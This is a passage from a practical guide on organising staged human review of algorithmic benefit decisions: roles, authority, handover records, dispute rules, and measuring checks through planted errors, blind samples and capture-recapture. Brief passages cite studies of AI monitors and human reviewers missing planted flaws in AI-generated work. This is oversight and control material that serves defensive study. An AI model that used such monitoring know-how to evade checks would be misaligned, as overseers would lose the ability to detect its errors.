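The list helps an office ask the right questions but can't show which answers work. No study has compared offices with and without the arrangements described below. Experiments support two of them, individual feedback and practice with the system's failures. Known failures in public services support the need for authority, time and protection from blame. The case for handover notes, rules for disagreement and a named owner for each decision rests mostly on professional judgement.

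*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* points out that management's regulations take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. The office's manual may allow A to hold any claim, while everybody knows that the manager dislikes held claims at the end of the month. So whoever designs the review has to ask the assessors how they really work.

### Who holds each position, and who may enter it?

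B's position is the hardest to fill because it requires knowledge of both benefits and software. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report by two health service bodies which found that English hospitals struggled to keep digital specialists, partly because the pay scale classed them as administrative or clerical staff. Few of these specialists held senior posts. A benefits office that pays its analyst as a clerk may lose her too, or find that caseworkers don't take her doubts seriously.

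Boundary rules should ensure that assessors can do the job before they start. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight, they often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them. Some followed the tool's recommendations uncritically.

The EDPS's 2026 checklist recommends listing the skills each role requires and making training compulsory, with exercises based on known failures. Such exercises may help, since research cited in the 2025 report found that people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. At the benefits office, A could practise on forms with missing decimal marks, and B on failed matches caused by protected addresses. The office would also have to review the training whenever it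 updates the software, because a new version may fail in new ways.

Morgan and colleagues warn that if an algorithm takes over the tasks on which junior staff used to learn, fewer people may later be able to oversee it. If the office replaced A with software that compares forms with payslips, future final assessors would never have spent a year seeing ordinary mistakes. The office could keep some manual checking as training, or rotate its assessors, which the checklist suggests to stop work becoming too habitual. Rotation would also teach C what A's notes tend to leave out. But it would take experienced people away from the checks they do best, and nobody has tested whether the benefits outweigh that loss in staged review.

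### What may each assessor do?

Each assessor needs the power to act on the errors she can find. Each must be able to correct her own part of the file. In addition, A must be able to hold the claim until a payslip arrives, B must be able to have the software recalculate the rest of the file, and C must be able to send the file back.

Reviewers who understand an algorithm can achieve little without the power to change how it is applied. In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The case doesn't show how many grades the group would have corrected if it had had that power.

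Scope rules can also undermine an assessor's authority by giving her too few options, even if she is completely free to override the algorithm. If C's screen offers only "pay", "refuse" and "investigate", she has no good option for the claimant whose rent is higher than her income. There may be an innocent explanation, so C needs to be able to pay for now and ask a question.

The EDPS's checklist recommends that staff who supervise an automated system have "stop-the-line" authority, meaning that they can halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisals. In a benefits office, one assessor's suspicion could then delay rent money for thousands of households. Letting any assessor halt only the group of claims that seems to be affected would be more proportionate. If 30 of the 10,000 claimants have protected addresses, B could stop those 30 claims while the office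 pays the other 9,970. Someone who can see results from all the claims would then decide whether to stop the rest.

### What does each assessor tell the next?

A staged process depends on the records people keep for one another. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose that organisations design automated decisions to be *reviewable*, which means keeping the records someone would need to assess a single decision or the whole process, from buying the software to handling complaints. They take the idea from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the right one.

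Cobbe and colleagues stress that records should show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from official procedure. They also warn against recording everything, because too much information can hide what matters and large stores of personal data create privacy risks. Gaps in a record can also make a problem appear to lie where it doesn't.

The note "Inputs checked" is a record with gaps, because it doesn't tell C which inputs A checked or what she compared them with. A more useful handover note for the mother's claim would look like this:

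| Item | What A did | What A did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Compared the form with the March payslip and corrected €145,000 to €1,450 | Whether she has a second job |
| Household | Compared the form with the population register | Whether anyone has moved out since the last update |
| Address | Confirmed that it is protected and entered the code | Nothing further needed |

The last column is probably the most valuable to C. If she wonders how the mother pays her rent, she can see that nobody has checked for a second job. The note leaves out A's opinion of the claim, which might anchor C's judgement. It also omits the protected address itself, following the checklist's advice to hide sensitive data that reviewers don't need.

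At one minute per claim, A would spend about 167 hours writing such notes on 10,000 claims. The software could fill in part of the table by logging which documents she opened, although opening a payslip doesn't prove that she read it. Cobbe and colleagues present a framework but did not test whether better records help assessors find errors, so an office should try short notes on a few hundred claims before it makes everyone write them.

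### Can junior staff question senior staff?

People also have to be willing to speak up. Morgan and colleagues cite research from hospitals suggesting that junior staff sometimes keep opinions, and even relevant facts, from their seniors. Juniors may be reluctant to question a consultant who questions them harshly, and they know that their progress depends partly on what seniors think of them.

The benefits office has the same problem if A is a junior clerk and C is a senior caseworker who writes A's annual appraisal. A then has a personal reason not to hold a file that C wants to close. This is more serious in staged review than in duplicate review, because A may be the only person who has compared the form with the payslip.

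The office could have someone other than C appraise A, and let A hold a claim without asking C first. C's manner also matters. C could ask "What did you compare the income with?", which invites a fact, rather than "The income's fine, isn't it?", which invites agreement. These remedies are plausible inferences from hospital research that Morgan and colleagues summarise second-hand, and it is unknown how far they would help in a benefits office.

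### What happens when assessors disagree?

Aggregation rules turn several judgements into one decision. In hospitals, a consultant's judgement counts for more than a junior's. The EDPS describes two ways to combine the judgements of two people under the four-eyes principle. In a *sequential* check, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a *parallel* check, both decide at the same time without knowing each other's answer. Staged review is sequential, but an office could still have two final assessors work in parallel on proposed refusals.

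The EDPS's checklist recommends a tie-breaker, which should allow disputes to go up to senior management if necessary and cover cases where a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence in its result. Without such a rule, the algorithm's answer may stand, as it sometimes did in the COMPAS experiment when groups used its prediction to break a tie.

In staged review, it makes sense to settle disputes differently depending on what they are about. If A and C disagree about the mother's income, a payslip can settle it, and C's higher rank is irrelevant. If they disagree about whether two missed appointments justify stopping a benefit, they need somebody who knows the rules. If B believes that the software mishandles empty address fields, an analyst has to look at the code.

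The person who settles a dispute should not be one of those who disagree, and needs to see the reasons on both sides. The arbiters in the London breast screening study rejected many correct findings from an AI that gave no reasons. An arbiter faces a similar problem when an assessor writes only "income wrong".

The office also has to decide what happens to the claimant in the meantime. If A suspects that the mother earns slightly more than she declared, the office could pay the undisputed part of the benefit and settle the rest within, say, five working days. If A suspects that the claimant doesn't exist, it would be safer to hold the money. The office should judge in advance which mistake does more harm and set these rules accordingly. Otherwise the outcome will depend on the software's default setting.

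### What do assessors gain or lose by objecting?

A right to override does little good if people get into trouble for using it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories by age, education, work history and other data. The category determined how much support a person received. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

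So the advisers' fear of having their changes recorded was only one of several obstacles, and we can't tell from the case how much each one mattered. The case is still good evidence that staff with a written power to override may be unable to use it, and that the pressure can come from a manager who is also afraid.

This complicates the advice in the EDPS's checklist that organisations should record and analyse all overrides. An office needs these records to find faults in its software. But if assessors have to explain overrides and not acceptances, accepting is quicker and safer for them. The office could remove the imbalance by asking for the same short note in both cases and examining accepted results as often as overridden ones.

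A similar tension arises over feedback. In the Berlin experiments on social loafing, people checked more carefully when they expected feedback on their own work. In Poland, knowing that someone could trace their changes seems to have made advisers more cautious about correcting the system. What people expected to happen next may explain both findings. Assessors have a reason to look for errors if they expect to hear about the ones they missed, and a reason to stay quiet if they expect trouble for disagreeing. It seems sensible to give feedback on wrong acceptances as well as wrong overrides, and to use it for training. However, the experiments had no threat of punishment and the Polish service had no such feedback scheme, so this combination remains untested.

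Reviewers also need enough time. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices processed. To protect assessors' time, the checklist recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and having assessors do nothing else while they are reviewing.

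The benefits office can easily underestimate the time it needs to resolve objections. If A, B and C each spend three minutes on each of the 10,000 claims, they need 1,500 hours. In the earlier example, they stopped about 1,600 claims between them. If each of these takes another 15 minutes to resolve, the total rises by 400 hours, or more than a quarter. An assessor with a target of 20 files an hour falls five files behind when she resolves one objection herself. She would then do best by not raising the objections she is employed to raise.

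An assessor who has time and authority may still not want to protect claimants. The EDPS's 2025 report lists *fitting intentions* among its conditions for effective oversight, meaning that the reviewer really tries to prevent harm. According to the report, employers shape these intentions through targets and budgets. If managers praise C only for the fraud she uncovers, she will probably give less attention to people whom the office has wrongly refused.

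### Who can change the algorithm?

If A corrects a missing decimal mark fifty times a month, the office should change the form. A can't do that herself, so she needs a way to reach somebody who can.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, divides human oversight into three layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with individual results before they cause harm. *Systemic* oversight covers many results and can include redesigning or retraining the system, or changing how people work with it. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. People in one layer can pass problems to another.

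A hiring example shows how the layers connect. Applicants record answers to interview questions, and an AI transcribes the answers and rates each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, which can lower the rating. A hiring manager who notices this can ignore the rating and assess the applicant without it. A technician compares ratings across groups of applicants and can switch the rating off altogether. A compliance officer judges whether the reported problems amount to unfair treatment, and can also stop the system.

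A, B and C all belong to the real-time layer, since each works on one claim at a time. Staged review therefore doesn't provide the other two layers, and an office that checks inputs, sub-decisions and final outputs may still have nobody comparing results across claims. The framework came out of a research seminar, and its co-authors wrote the examples to test whether their template was practical. They haven't shown that organisations with three layers make fewer mistakes.

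The people who choose an algorithm also need to know how often, and in which cases, assessors override it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who choose an algorithm from the assessors who use it to decide about individuals. If assessors can override the algorithm freely, the people who chose it have no control over the overall result. Even a small allowance for overrides can mean that the algorithm which looked best on its own is no longer the best choice. They suggest that managers could choose the algorithm that does best under the most damaging overrides the rules allow. That seems too pessimistic for an office with good records, which can plan for what its assessors do in practice.

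Assessors, in turn, need to know the managers' goals. Suppose the benefits office adopts new software mainly to reduce wrongful refusals, but C thinks it is meant to detect fraud. She may undo much of the improvement while doing what she thinks is her job. If there are several final assessors, they also have to coordinate. If one clears most flagged single parents in the city and another clears almost none in the countryside, claimants get different treatment even if each assessor is consistent.

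Reporting faults has to count as part of the work. Morgan and colleagues observe that consultants gain something from training a junior colleague but may have less incentive to oversee and improve an algorithm. An assessor who reports the empty address fields and never hears back will probably stop reporting. The office could set a deadline for replying to each report, even if the reply is that it will not change the software.

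The EDPS's checklist also recommends that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation should not use it until the underlying problem is fixed. Otherwise, good assessors could keep a bad system in use by quietly correcting its results.

### Does anybody answer for the whole decision?

The main objection to dividing review is that it may leave nobody responsible. Suppose the mother's claim contains the swapped digits from the earlier example, €1,540 instead of €1,450, and the office pays her too little. A might sincerely argue that she checks forms and someone else would have noticed the error, B that the estimate followed correctly from the form, and C that her colleagues had already approved the figures.

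*Keeping an Eye on AI* gives some support to this worry. Its completed template for the hiring example identifies a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two overseers the organisation had formally appointed. Its air traffic control example lists unclear responsibilities between a controller and a supervisor as a way oversight may fail. These cases are imagined, so they show that the problem can persist despite a formal appointment, but not how often it occurs.

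The usual reply is that people can share the work while one named person is accountable for the decision and the organisation remains responsible. Hospitals in England and Wales already do this by giving each admitted patient a named responsible consultant, although other members of the team may still be liable for their own part of the treatment. Cobbe and colleagues explain a related principle in English administrative law, under which an official whom the law appoints to decide may take advice but can't hand over the decision entirely to somebody else. On this model, A and B would advise C, who would make the decision.

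Three versions of the underpayment show how well the reply works. In the first, A had the payslip but overlooked the swapped digits. C had no reason to doubt the figure, but as the owner she has to explain the mistake to the mother and correct it. A needs to learn what she missed. In the second, A wrote "no payslip received" and C approved the claim anyway. C is responsible for the mistake as well as for correcting it, because she knew that nobody had verified the income. In the third, a manager gave A 400 files a day, which left little more than a minute for each. Blaming A or C would hide the cause, and the manager should answer for the workload. In every version, the office owes the mother the missing money.

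So ownership works if it means a duty to explain and put things right, without automatically meaning blame. Otherwise C becomes a *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Elish's term for the person closest to a failure who takes the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. To avoid this, the EDPS recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the design, procedures and working conditions, and not only in what the last person to handle the case did.

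C needs access to the whole file and the power to send it back, as much to take ownership of the decision as to satisfy the law. But if she protects herself by repeating every check, the office pays for three assessors and gets little more than one person's work. A reasonable compromise is for her to start from the notes and open the original documents when something looks odd or hasn't been checked.

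A and B may take less care if they know that C will answer for the result, so they have to remain answerable for their own checks. C also can't reasonably answer for a fault that only appears across many files, such as the rule that penalises protected addresses, so the algorithm needs a separate owner. With these additions, the reply seems convincing in principle, but no study has tested whether naming an owner leads to fewer errors or faster corrections.

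### Roles for the benefits office

An office could allocate the roles as follows. The deadline and job titles are illustrative.

| Role | Sees | May do | Passes on | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, input assessor (benefits clerk) | Form, payslip and register, but no score | Correct an input, ask the claimant, hold the claim | What she compared, corrected and did not check | Her own checks |
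| B, sub-decision assessor (caseworker trained on the software) | A's note, income estimate, address match, risk score and the rules behind them | Correct a sub-decision and rerun the software, halt similar claims | Corrections, and results she cannot explain | Her own checks |
| C, final assessor (senior caseworker) | The whole file, but the score only after recording a first view | Pay, refuse, investigate, pay for now, send the file back | Her decision and reasons | The decision, including explaining and correcting it |
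| Arbiter (caseworker from another team) | The disputed point and the evidence on both sides | Settle the dispute within five working days | The ruling and its reasons | The ruling |
| System owner (head of software) | Corrections, overrides and reported faults from all claims | Change or suspend the software | A reply to whoever reported the fault | Faults that recur across claims |
| Compliance officer | Complaints, and results for different groups | Order a change or a suspension | Findings to the director | Checking that the process meets legal duties |
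| Director | Workloads, delays and the compliance officer's findings | Set staffing and maximum workloads, compensate claimants | The office's priorities to all assessors | Working conditions, and the office's duties to claimants |

One person can hold more than one of these roles, so a small office doesn't need seven people. A could also do B's job if she finishes the inputs before she opens the score, though the office would lose a second person's fresh view. C could serve as arbiter for another team's claims, but not for her own. The system owner should not also be the compliance officer, because she would be judging her own software.

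## How can an organisation measure whether each check works?

Once A, B and C start work, the office needs to know how many errors each catches. The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of the algorithm's results that assessors change. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests tracking it, but only as a starting point for investigation.

Suppose C overrides 2 per cent of results, or 200 in 10,000. That could be excellent or terrible:

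| Results the algorithm gets wrong | Wrong results C overrides | Errors she misses | Sound results she spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 200 (2%) | 20 | 180 | 180 |

If the algorithm errs in 2 per cent of cases and C corrects exactly those, she catches every error. If it errs in 10 per cent and she still corrects only 2 per cent, she misses four errors out of five. If most of her overrides are mistaken, her review raises the number of wrong decisions the office makes from 200 to 360.

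The office therefore needs a separate estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write and test software, recommends comparing this error rate with the reviewer's override rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. A high override rate doesn't prove that the reviews are good either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so somebody has to read a sample of the cases. Setting a target for the override rate would make things worse, because C could meet her manager's target of 4 per cent by overriding any 400 claims.

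### Hits and false alarms

Two other figures are more useful. An assessor's *hit rate* is the share of wrong results that she stops, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound results that she stops. If the algorithm's error rate is e, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, then

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

If 4 per cent of the algorithm's results are wrong, an assessor with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent will override 3.2 + 4.8 = 8 per cent of all results. Even though she is fairly good, 60 per cent of her overrides are mistaken, because sound results far outnumber wrong ones.

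Each stage needs its own pair of figures:

| Assessor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Share of files with an input error that she corrects or holds | Share of files with correct inputs that she changes or holds |
| B | Share of wrong sub-decisions that she corrects or queries | Share of correct sub-decisions that she changes or queries |
| C | Share of wrong proposals reaching her that she stops | Share of sound proposals reaching her that she stops |

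C's hit rate should leave out errors that A and B have already removed. Otherwise, her rate would fall as they caught more errors. The office should also record whether each correction was right, since A could notice the missing decimal mark but still enter the wrong amount, such as €14,500.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell wrong results from sound ones from the readiness to object. The standard measure of ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong results stopped, F is the share of sound results stopped, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. An assessor who stops 80 per cent of wrong results and 5 per cent of sound ones scores about 2.5. A colleague who stops 90 per cent of wrong results and 12 per cent of sound ones has about the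 same score. She catches more errors because she objects more readily, and the office could get a similar result by telling the first assessor to be stricter.

An office that counts only the flaws its checkers catch can mistake more frequent flagging for better checking. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked work, half of it flawed. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done reduced misses from 1.4 per cent to zero but raised false alarms from 39 to 60 per cent. That change is worthwhile only if a miss does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 4 per cent of the work were flawed, as in the benefits office, a miss would have to do about 360 times as much harm. People may react differently to such a record, but the same calculation applies to them.

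### Planting errors

To calculate a hit rate, the organisation has to know which results are wrong, and the surest way is to plant errors deliberately. It regularly introduces misleading data or algorithmic outputs and sees whether the assessor objects, a practice the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls "mystery-shopping".

To test A, the office could invent a claimant whose payslip shows €1,450 but whose form says €1,540. To test B, it could use a correct form but include a wrong income estimate or a failed match for a protected address in the file. To test C, it could make everything up to that point correct but include a proposal to refuse the claim over two missed appointments, even though the file contains a hospital letter explaining both.

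If A misses a planted error, the office should leave it in the file to see whether anyone else notices it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. At the catch rates assumed earlier for the benefits office, A would find 60 of 100 planted input errors and C would find 8 of the other 40, so 32 per cent would get past everybody. C's 20 per cent catch rate applies only to errors that A missed, which may be harder to find, so C also needs planted errors of her own.

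No real claimant should lose money because of a test. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only where this doesn't affect individuals or the operators' performance, so the office should create files for invented claimants instead of altering real ones.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has done this since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a quality division outside the laboratory sections prepares cases with made-up names and addresses. For fingerprint tests, staff volunteers have their prints in the local database under aliases. The state and federal databases hold the volunteers' real names, so the invented crimes are always property or non-violent ones, for which examiners don't search those databases. The division also warns the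 police officer named on the request, in case an analyst calls with a question.

A benefits office would similarly have to block payments, letters and data sharing for its invented claimants, and have someone ready to answer when A asks for a payslip. It should also keep the test claims out of its statistics and the software's training data.

The tests have to look real, because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, both misses and false positives, on blind samples than on declared ones. Houston's analysts recognised 51 of the 901 planted cases they completed by the end of 2018. Some had suspiciously neat handwriting on their forms. One examiner correctly identified a test after thinking the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. Analysts who spot a test get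 a gift card and those who guess wrong pay a dollar, which encourages them to tell the quality division how they recognised the test.

All 901 results were satisfactory, but examiners knew they were taking part in 40 of those cases. Excluding these and those they recognised as tests leaves about 810. With no failures in 810 tests, the true failure rate could still be almost 0.4 per cent. The standard was also lenient in places. A fingerprint test counted as satisfactory if the analyst used the right technique, even if no print appeared.

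In one planted drugs case, two checks failed in a row. The form had a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. A supervisor was supposed to look for the tick and an analyst was supposed to make sure it had been acted on, but both missed it. The two were checking the same small item, and the laboratory responded by having a third person check it too. An office should therefore follow each planted error through the process, and not just mark the final answer right or wrong.

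Somebody also has to check the planted test samples, because they can contain mistakes. In one case, an analyst found methamphetamine in a planted sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample.

### How many plants are enough?

If an assessor finds a share p of n planted errors, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a hit rate of 60 per cent, this gives:

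| Planted errors | Likely range of the true hit rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 41–79% |
| 100 | 50–70% |
| 400 | 55–65% |

A hundred errors per stage would be enough to tell a good check from a poor one. Three stages would need 300 test claims, which would add 3 per cent to the office's 10,000. Houston's target is for tests to equal 5 per cent of monthly casework. If each assessor spent three minutes on each test claim, the tests would take up to 45 hours of checking, plus the time needed to create them. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs, which submitted about 70 cases a month in 2018, needs at least two full-time staff.

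The office would also need sound test claims to measure false alarms, though it can estimate these with less work by re-examining a sample of the real claims that assessors stopped.

Planting errors to measure a check also changes the checkers' work. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, partly because screeners overlook more threats when threats are rare. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the images make targets more frequent and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. In the benefits office, 300 planted errors would raise the share of wrong claims from 4 to almost 7 per cent. That may well make assessors more alert, so the office can't assume they would do as well if it stopped planting errors.

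### Errors nobody thought to plant

An organisation can test a check by planting errors, but only errors it can imagine. To find others, it has to look at real cases in ways that don't depend on the algorithm.

The office can have C decide some claims without seeing the algorithm's output. Suppose it picks 400 claims at random and hides the output for half of them. C disagrees with the algorithm on 16 of the 200 claims where the output is hidden, but overrides it on only 4 of the 200 where she can see it. Seeing the output has apparently prevented about 12 disagreements. To learn whether it made her decisions more or less accurate, someone has to check all the claims against the original documents. The exercise also shows whether she could still do the job if the software failed.

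Another way is to re-examine a random sample of the claims that the algorithm did not flag. In the earlier appeals example, the algorithm approved 8,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. A random tenth of the 8,000 payments would contain about 10 errors, so the office would estimate a total of 100, with a likely range of about 50 to 180. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example sampling rate for decision logs and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes.

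Reviewing unflagged cases can also make an office less dependent on its software. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for America's food benefit programme. When the simulated AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, instead of 80 per cent, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review raised the number to 25. These figures depend on assumed detection and correction rates, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting results.

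Complaints also reveal errors, but they miss many, as appeals do. It helps to record when each real error was found, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends for defects in AI-generated work. If claimants keep reporting wrong incomes after payment, A's check is missing these errors, even if she scores well on planted ones.

### Estimating what everybody missed

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate the number of errors that no one found. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

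Suppose two clerks independently check the same forms. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The first clerk found 20 of the second's 30 errors, so she seems to find about two thirds of all errors. If her 40 are two thirds of the total, the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the clerks found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 that neither found. The estimate also gives their hit rates, 67 and 50 per cent, without anyone planting errors. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be between 50 and 70.

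The method relies on the checks being independent. Suppose there are another 40 errors that neither clerk can see, perhaps because both learned the same wrong rule about protected addresses. Their findings and the estimate stay the same, but the real total is 100 and the clerks missed 50. Errors that are obvious to both clerks also lower the estimate, because they increase the overlap. With 25 shared errors instead of 20, the estimate falls to 48. So when clerks have similar blind spots, the office should treat the result as a minimum.

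An organisation can test whether clerks miss errors independently of each other by planting a known number of errors in the forms. If it plants 60, and the overlap between the planted errors each clerk finds implies that there were only 46, the clerks tend to miss the same ones.

An office with staged review needs a sample that two people check at the same stage, for example 500 forms that a second clerk compares with the same payslips before anyone enters A's corrections. A third person has to confirm the errors, because false alarms would distort the count. Comparing A with C wouldn't work, because A corrects the input errors she finds, so C never sees them, the overlap is zero and the formula is meaningless. Even if A left the errors in, she and C look at different material and would find different errors, so the estimate would be far too high.

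### Taking a stage away

A stage's hit rate overstates what it adds, because someone further along would have caught part of the errors anyway. With the benefits office's earlier figures:

| Stage | Errors its assessor finds | Errors C would have found anyway | Errors the stage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 45 |

These numbers hold only if C works the same way with or without her colleagues, and experiments on social loafing give reason to doubt that she does. An organisation can find out only by removing a stage and comparing the results with and without it.

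The office could randomly assign half the claims to go through all three assessors and the other half to skip A. C should know which claims skipped A, because she would know if the office removed that stage permanently. A separate team, not told which claims skipped A, would then check every result against the original documents. Nothing else should differ between the groups, unlike in the MASAI trial, which removed a reader and added an AI at the same time.

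In the example, 141 errors per 10,000 claims get past the full team, and 237 would do so without A. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the office would need about 3,200 claims in each group. For B, whose contribution is smaller, it would need about 12,500 in each group, which is more than it has. The trial can be much smaller if the office plants errors. With 50 planted input errors in each group, about 16 should get past the team with A and 40 without her. But this would measure A's value only for the kinds of errors the office thought to plant.

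People whose claims skip a check bear an extra risk, so the office should recheck those claims before refusing anyone. It could avoid adding this risk by running the trial when it introduces a new check, since no one would lose a protection they already had.

### When monitoring discourages objections

Measuring assessors' work could make them worse at it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly. It cites an adviser from the pilot of the Polish employment service's system, who recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves".

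The objection is serious, but the Polish staff expected to get into trouble for correcting the system. Planted errors create the opposite incentive, because an assessor who accepts everything fails the test. The office can reinforce that incentive by explaining beforehand what it measures and why, and by protecting people from blame for honest mistakes.

The organisation should also be careful with individual scores. If five clerks share 100 planted input errors, each gets 20, and a clerk who catches 60 per cent of hers could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Ranking the clerks on such figures would be unfair and frightening. A quality unit could give each clerk her own results privately and report only the stage's total to her manager, unless someone keeps missing errors after training. The Berlin experiments didn't test whether private feedback is enough to keep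 people careful.

An office can also measure the chilling effect. A respondent in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation suggested letting assessors record when they disagree with the algorithm. If C's recorded first view differs from the algorithm's result in 60 cases and she overrides only 10, the office should ask her about the other 50. She may have changed her mind for good reasons after seeing the score, or she may have been afraid to object. If such cases become more common after the office announces its monitoring, fear is the more likely explanation.
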